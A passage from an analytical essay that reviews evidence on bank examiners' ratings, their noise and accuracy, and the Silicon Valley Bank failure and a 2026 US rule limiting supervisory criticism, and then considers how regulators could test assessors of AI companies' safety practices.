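| Failing banks, last five years | 6% | 46% | 12% | 13% | 24% |
| Failing banks, last year | 1% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 70% |

In the last year before banks failed, the ratings could identify about 75% of them while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of other banks, or close to 90% while wrongly flagging about 5%.

Even so, most warnings would not precede a failure, because failures are rare. Suppose 40 of 10,000 banks fail in a year. The stricter cut-off would catch 30 of them and flag about 100 banks that survive. The looser one would catch 36 and flag about 500 survivors. Some of those survivors may have been in trouble and recovered because the examiners stepped in, so the warnings about them would not have been mistakes.

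The short-term accuracy is also partly circular, because supervisors usually decide when a failing bank closes. All but 28 of 557 failures happened on a Friday, the day the authorities prefer. A rating of 5 therefore partly predicts when the examiners' own agencies will close the bank.

The ratings were much less useful as an early warning. In the five years before a failure, more than half of them were still 1 or 2. Correia and colleagues also found that simple financial measures predicted failure better than the ratings did at longer horizons. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that experts will notice decline years before it shows in the figures. The management rating doesn't appear to have been an exception, since the ratings for capital, asset quality and earnings were the ones that most often worsened before a failure.

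But the figures themselves depended on the examiners. Banks have some freedom over when to report that a loan has gone bad, and they often corrected their accounts after an examiner's visit. In the five years before a failure, a typical bank's equity fell by about 9% of its assets, and about 4 points of that fall appeared only when the bank revised accounts it had already filed. Revisions were more common after visits from federal examiners, who tend to be stricter than state ones, so the examiners probably caused at least some of them. Without these visits, a regulator waiting for the capital ratio to fall would have been relying on a ratio that was too high.

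Legal thresholds based on such ratios also tended to take effect late. Supervisors can issue their most drastic order only when a bank is legally undercapitalised. About three quarters of the failed banks never received this order, possibly because many became critically short of capital only just before they failed. Supervisors had taken some kind of public action against at least 80% of the failed banks, but also against about 35% of the survivors.

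### What stricter examiners changed

Strict examiners visit troubled banks more often, so a simple comparison would make strictness look harmful. Correia and colleagues avoided this problem with a natural experiment. Many smaller banks alternate between state and federal examiners, so when Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, it was largely chance whether a bank was due for a federal visit in the next 18 months.

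Among about 3,600 such banks, those that got the stricter examiners received worse ratings and paid lower dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail by the end of 2013, a large difference when only 3.4% of all the banks failed. The strict examiners made banks admit losses, and supervisors then closed some that more lenient examiners would have let continue, so the strictness probably did not ruin healthy banks.

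Banks that failed under strict supervision did so more than a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund about 9 cents less per dollar of assets, compared with an average cost of 22 cents. The saving estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 116 failures. A drawback of strict supervision was that these banks lent less during a severe recession, including in loan categories that were holding up fairly well.

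This is good evidence that acting earlier can limit a loss that has already begun, but weaker evidence that it can prevent one, because the housing crash had damaged many of these banks before the examiners arrived.

### Do examiners know more than the figures?

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested whether examiners do more than repeat what a bank's accounts already imply. It used 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 2005 and 2023. The Federal Reserve rates these companies on a similar scale from 1 to 5. A model that used financial data, share prices where available, and the company's previous rating explained 70% to 80% of the variation in new ratings.

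Most of an examiner's conclusion was therefore predictable before the visit. But the model's inputs included the previous rating, which was itself partly a judgment, so financial figures alone must explain a smaller share.

The researchers then looked at the part of the ratings that the model could not explain. If it reflected private information, ratings should differ more from the model's prediction when examiners can learn more than outsiders, and they did. The average difference was 0.22 of a grade. It was about 12% smaller when examiners worked off-site and 15% smaller when their office was more than 50 miles away. It was also about a fifth smaller for companies with publicly traded shares, about which outsiders already know a good deal.

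Personal bias could also explain this pattern. An examiner who meets a bank's managers in person may learn something important, or may simply like or dislike them, and either would move the rating further from the prediction. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research in which people gave too much weight to face-to-face impressions. Telling the two explanations apart requires checking what happened to the banks afterwards.

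It is hard to test how well examiners' judgment predicts trouble, because a bad rating changes a bank's behaviour. In the holding company study, a rating one grade tougher than predicted was followed by a 5.9% fall in assets. If a bank stays healthy after a bad rating, the examiner may have been wrong, or the rating may have led the bank to improve. Agarwal and colleagues dealt with this by looking at loans that banks had made before the examination, over a period too short for the rating to affect them much. They used 13,020 examinations from 1998 to early 2020.

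When examiners rated a bank more harshly than its figures suggested, its existing loans got worse in the next quarter. The examiners' ratings also predicted such changes better than a simple formula based only on the bank's figures, so the examiners had useful information that the formula left out. Beyhaghi and colleagues found a similar sign in their own data, where unexpectedly lenient ratings were followed by slightly more bad loans.

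The examiners' advantage was modest, since none of the methods predicted changes in loan performance well. The examiners beat only a simple formula. Agarwal and colleagues chose not to test them against advanced machine learning because it was improving so fast that the result would soon have been out of date. The study is therefore not evidence that examiners would beat the best models of 2026.

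### The luck of the examiner

The same study has the best evidence on noise, the disagreement between assessors with the same information. No two lead examiners rated the same bank at the same time, so the researchers relied on examiners rotating among the banks in a state. Over many visits, each examiner should see roughly the same mixture of good and bad banks, so if one is consistently harsher, the reason is probably the examiner rather than the banks.

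From these differences, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a sound bank that should have received a 2 had a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting a 3 or worse because of who examined it, and a 5% chance of getting a 1 for the same reason. If examinations were independent, the bank would have about a 35% chance of getting at least one undeserved rating of 3 or worse in ten examinations.

When a bank's rating was one point worse because of which examiner it got, its main capital ratio rose by 1.79 percentage points within a year, about a quarter of its usual level, and its loan growth fell by almost 10 points. The effects lasted for up to three years. Banks also held more capital and lent less in states where examiners were harder to predict, apparently to prepare for the chance of a harsh one. This strongly supports the objection that judgment without measures is unfair. A harsh examiner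 at one bank and a lenient one at another don't cancel out, because the first bank turns away good borrowers while the second takes risks that nobody stops.

Much of the disagreement came from how examiners weighted the six ratings, so two examiners could agree on all six and still give the bank different composite ratings. On average, examiners gave management 49% of the weight in the composite, compared with 12% for capital, and management's share rose to 56% after the financial crisis.

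Agarwal and colleagues tried a fixed set of weights that still gave management the largest share of the six components, at 29%. Composite ratings calculated with these weights predicted the performance of existing loans slightly better than the examiners' own composites. The examiners' composites better predicted the next year's rating, but the next examiner had seen the previous rating and may have stayed close to it. Examiners who departed furthest from the figures were no more accurate than those who stayed near them. The researchers concluded that moderate limits on discretion could reduce noise without losing useful information.

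Differences in toughness among the Federal Reserve's examiners also persisted from one company to the next. An examiner whose ratings of other companies had been one grade tougher than predicted rated the next company about a quarter of a grade tougher, on average.

Examiners can also become more lenient or tougher together. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that ratings were on average 0.28 of a grade more lenient than predicted at their most lenient and 0.08 tougher in 2014, then became lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. The most lenient ratings came during the crisis of 2007 to 2009, which doesn't fit well with the researchers' description of the pattern as leniency in good times and severity after bad ones. Perhaps banks' figures collapsed faster than examiners were willing to change their minds. Comparing examiners with one another would not have revealed the problem, because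 they had moved in the same direction.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of its own conduct that April.

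In the summer of 2022, examiners lowered the bank's management rating, the most subjective of the component ratings, to 3, which signalled a problem. They left every other component at 2.

The studies disagree about the bank's composite rating. Agarwal and colleagues report that it was 3, because of the weight given to management, and treat the case as one where discretion helped. Correia and colleagues report that it was 2 and treat the bank as a rare failure that the ratings did not predict. Both cite the Federal Reserve's review. On either account, the examiners had doubts about the bank's management but gave satisfactory ratings to its liquidity and its exposure to interest rates, the two things that destroyed it.

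Supervisors had noticed many more problems than the ratings showed. In late 2021 they criticised how the bank managed its liquidity, in May 2022 its board oversight, risk management and internal audit, and in November 2022 its handling of interest rate risk. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors were planning to downgrade its rating for interest rate risk and still preparing an enforcement action over its risk management. The review concluded that they had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found.

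People who trust examiners' judgment can argue that it worked at Silicon Valley Bank and that the supervisory agency was too slow to act on it. Their opponents can argue that 31 findings were too many, because a board that receives a long list of criticisms may not realise that two of them describe problems that could close the bank. Both explanations are plausible, and their remedies are compatible. Examiners could rank their findings by how much damage each problem might do and, when they issue a serious one, decide what will happen if the bank misses the deadline for fixing it. The supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank had to work out the next step while the danger grew.

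### The American dispute over what examiners may criticise

In August 2026, two American bank regulators adopted a rule that limits formal criticism of banks. They were the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks. OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) lets examiners issue a matter requiring attention only if a bank has broken a banking law, or has departed from generally accepted standards of prudence in a way that has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or cause a loss to the insurance fund. The rule does not cover the Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, so it would not have applied to that bank.

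The agencies define harm to a bank's finances as losses or other damage to its capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. These are all the CAMELS components except management.

Examiners can still mention weak procedures in an informal "supervisory observation". The bank doesn't have to act on it or show it to the board, and examiners may not track whether the bank made any changes. If the bank ignores the same observation at visit after visit, that alone is not a reason to escalate. If Pellworth had been a bank, an examiner could have pointed out its growing list of exceptions every year without being entitled to an answer, but could have taken the exceptions into account in Pellworth's rating.

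Supporters of the rule told the agencies that a high share of findings had nothing to do with financial risk, and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. One argued that regulators should have made policy through public rules rather than privately, one bank at a time. The OCC expects the rule to save its banks more than $100 million a year. The evidence on noise strengthens the supporters' case, because a demand that depends on which examiner visits is hard to justify to the bank that pays for it. The example of Silicon Valley Bank also supports their case, since examiners who spend less time on paperwork might look harder at a bank's bonds.

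Opponents replied that by the time material harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. They also warned that banks could raise profits by neglecting controls, and that examiners would be unable to address improbable but severe dangers. Some argued that weak policies and procedures are leading indicators of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC answered that these commenters had not demonstrated the link, and that the claim was "not consistent with the agencies' supervisory experience".

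It is odd to reject expert judgment for lack of evidence by appealing to experience. Research doesn't settle the question either. Examiners' judgment predicted bad loans better than a simple formula, which suggests that they learn something useful that isn't in the accounts. But that finding covers only the next few months, and at longer horizons the financial measures did better than the ratings. None of these studies tested the point in dispute, whether weak procedures in particular lead to losses years later.

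The agencies also argue that their standard could have dealt with Silicon Valley Bank, because throughout 2022 examiners could have treated a sharp rise in interest rates as reasonably foreseeable and issued a formal demand. This is convincing for the bank's bonds, but less so for its weak board oversight and internal audit, which examiners might have had to leave as observations. The agencies acknowledge that the rule could delay the discovery of some risks and, in extreme cases, lead to a bank failure, though they consider this unlikely. Under this standard, examiners would also have found it hard to formally criticise Commonwealth Bank's complacency until it produced a loss or a violation, whereas the Australian regulator responded to it by requiring extra capital.

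Even the OCC and FDIC refused to make examiners quantify how likely a harm was and how large it would be, as some commenters wanted, because such figures would rest on subjective assumptions and give "a false sense of precision". Examiners must justify their conclusions with "objective facts and sound reasoning", and the bank can appeal those conclusions. The rule also requires stronger evidence for stronger measures. A formal demand requires harm that examiners could reasonably expect, while an order against an unsafe practice generally requires harm that is likely.

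A second proposal would base CAMELS ratings more closely on whatever materially affects a bank's finances and end the special consideration for management. The council through which American bank regulators coordinate their examinations made the proposal in May 2026, and it was still pending when the two agencies finished their rule. The evidence from Agarwal and colleagues supports giving management less than half of the weight, and perhaps fixing the weights in advance. But their better-performing formula still gave management more weight than anything else, so the evidence doesn't support treating it as a minor matter.

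### Testing assessors of AI companies

Economists could measure the accuracy of bank ratings because they had data on thousands of banks and hundreds of failures. If a regulator rated the twelve AI companies with published safety frameworks every year for a decade, it would have 120 ratings and perhaps no catastrophe to compare them with, so nobody could calculate what percentage of disasters the ratings predict.

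Bank examiners also have advantages that an AI assessor lacks. They train on the job for at least a year and stay for about 14 years on average. They work from standard accounts, and the banks they examine usually decline over several years as loans go bad. An AI company could have a serious accident without first showing a decline in any figures that outsiders can see.

Noise is easier to study because it can be measured without any accidents. A regulator could send two teams to the same company, keep them apart and compare their conclusions, which the bank researchers never had the chance to do. Suppose the two teams each sort the twelve companies into "sound" and "worrying". If both teams decided by tossing coins, they would agree on about six. Agreement on seven would therefore be a good reason not to impose anything costly on one team's word. Agreement on eleven or more would happen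 by chance only about once in 300 attempts, so a company could no longer plausibly complain that its result depended on which team had visited.

Two teams that agree may still both be wrong, particularly if their standards have loosened together, as those of the Federal Reserve's examiners may have. A regulator could check for this by slipping the same anonymised case file into the assessors' work every year. If a file that seemed worrying in 2027 seems normal in 2030, the assessors' standards have loosened.

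Assessors' accuracy can be tested on outcomes less severe than a catastrophe, just as Agarwal and colleagues used bad loans rather than failed banks. Before each release, assessors could record how likely they think outside testers are to break the model's safeguards within a month, or how likely the company is to miss its own deadline for fixing a known fault. At twelve companies with three releases a year each, three such predictions per release would give 108 results a year. Those results would show whether the assessors understood how the companies worked, but not how close any company was to a disaster.

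The holding company study gives some support for using embedded assessors, because on-site visits seemed most informative where outsiders had the least knowledge. The assessors' predictions would still need the same checks.

Correcting the accounts may be the easiest part of bank examiners' work to copy. Pellworth's 100% completion rate includes tests on near-final models. Suppose its framework requires 50 tests, and each exception was one test that did not use the final version. An inspector who did not count those tests as completed would put the rates for the four releases at 100%, 98%, 94% and 92%. The inspector could do this without predicting anything, and Pellworth's directors would see a falling completion rate that they could ask about.
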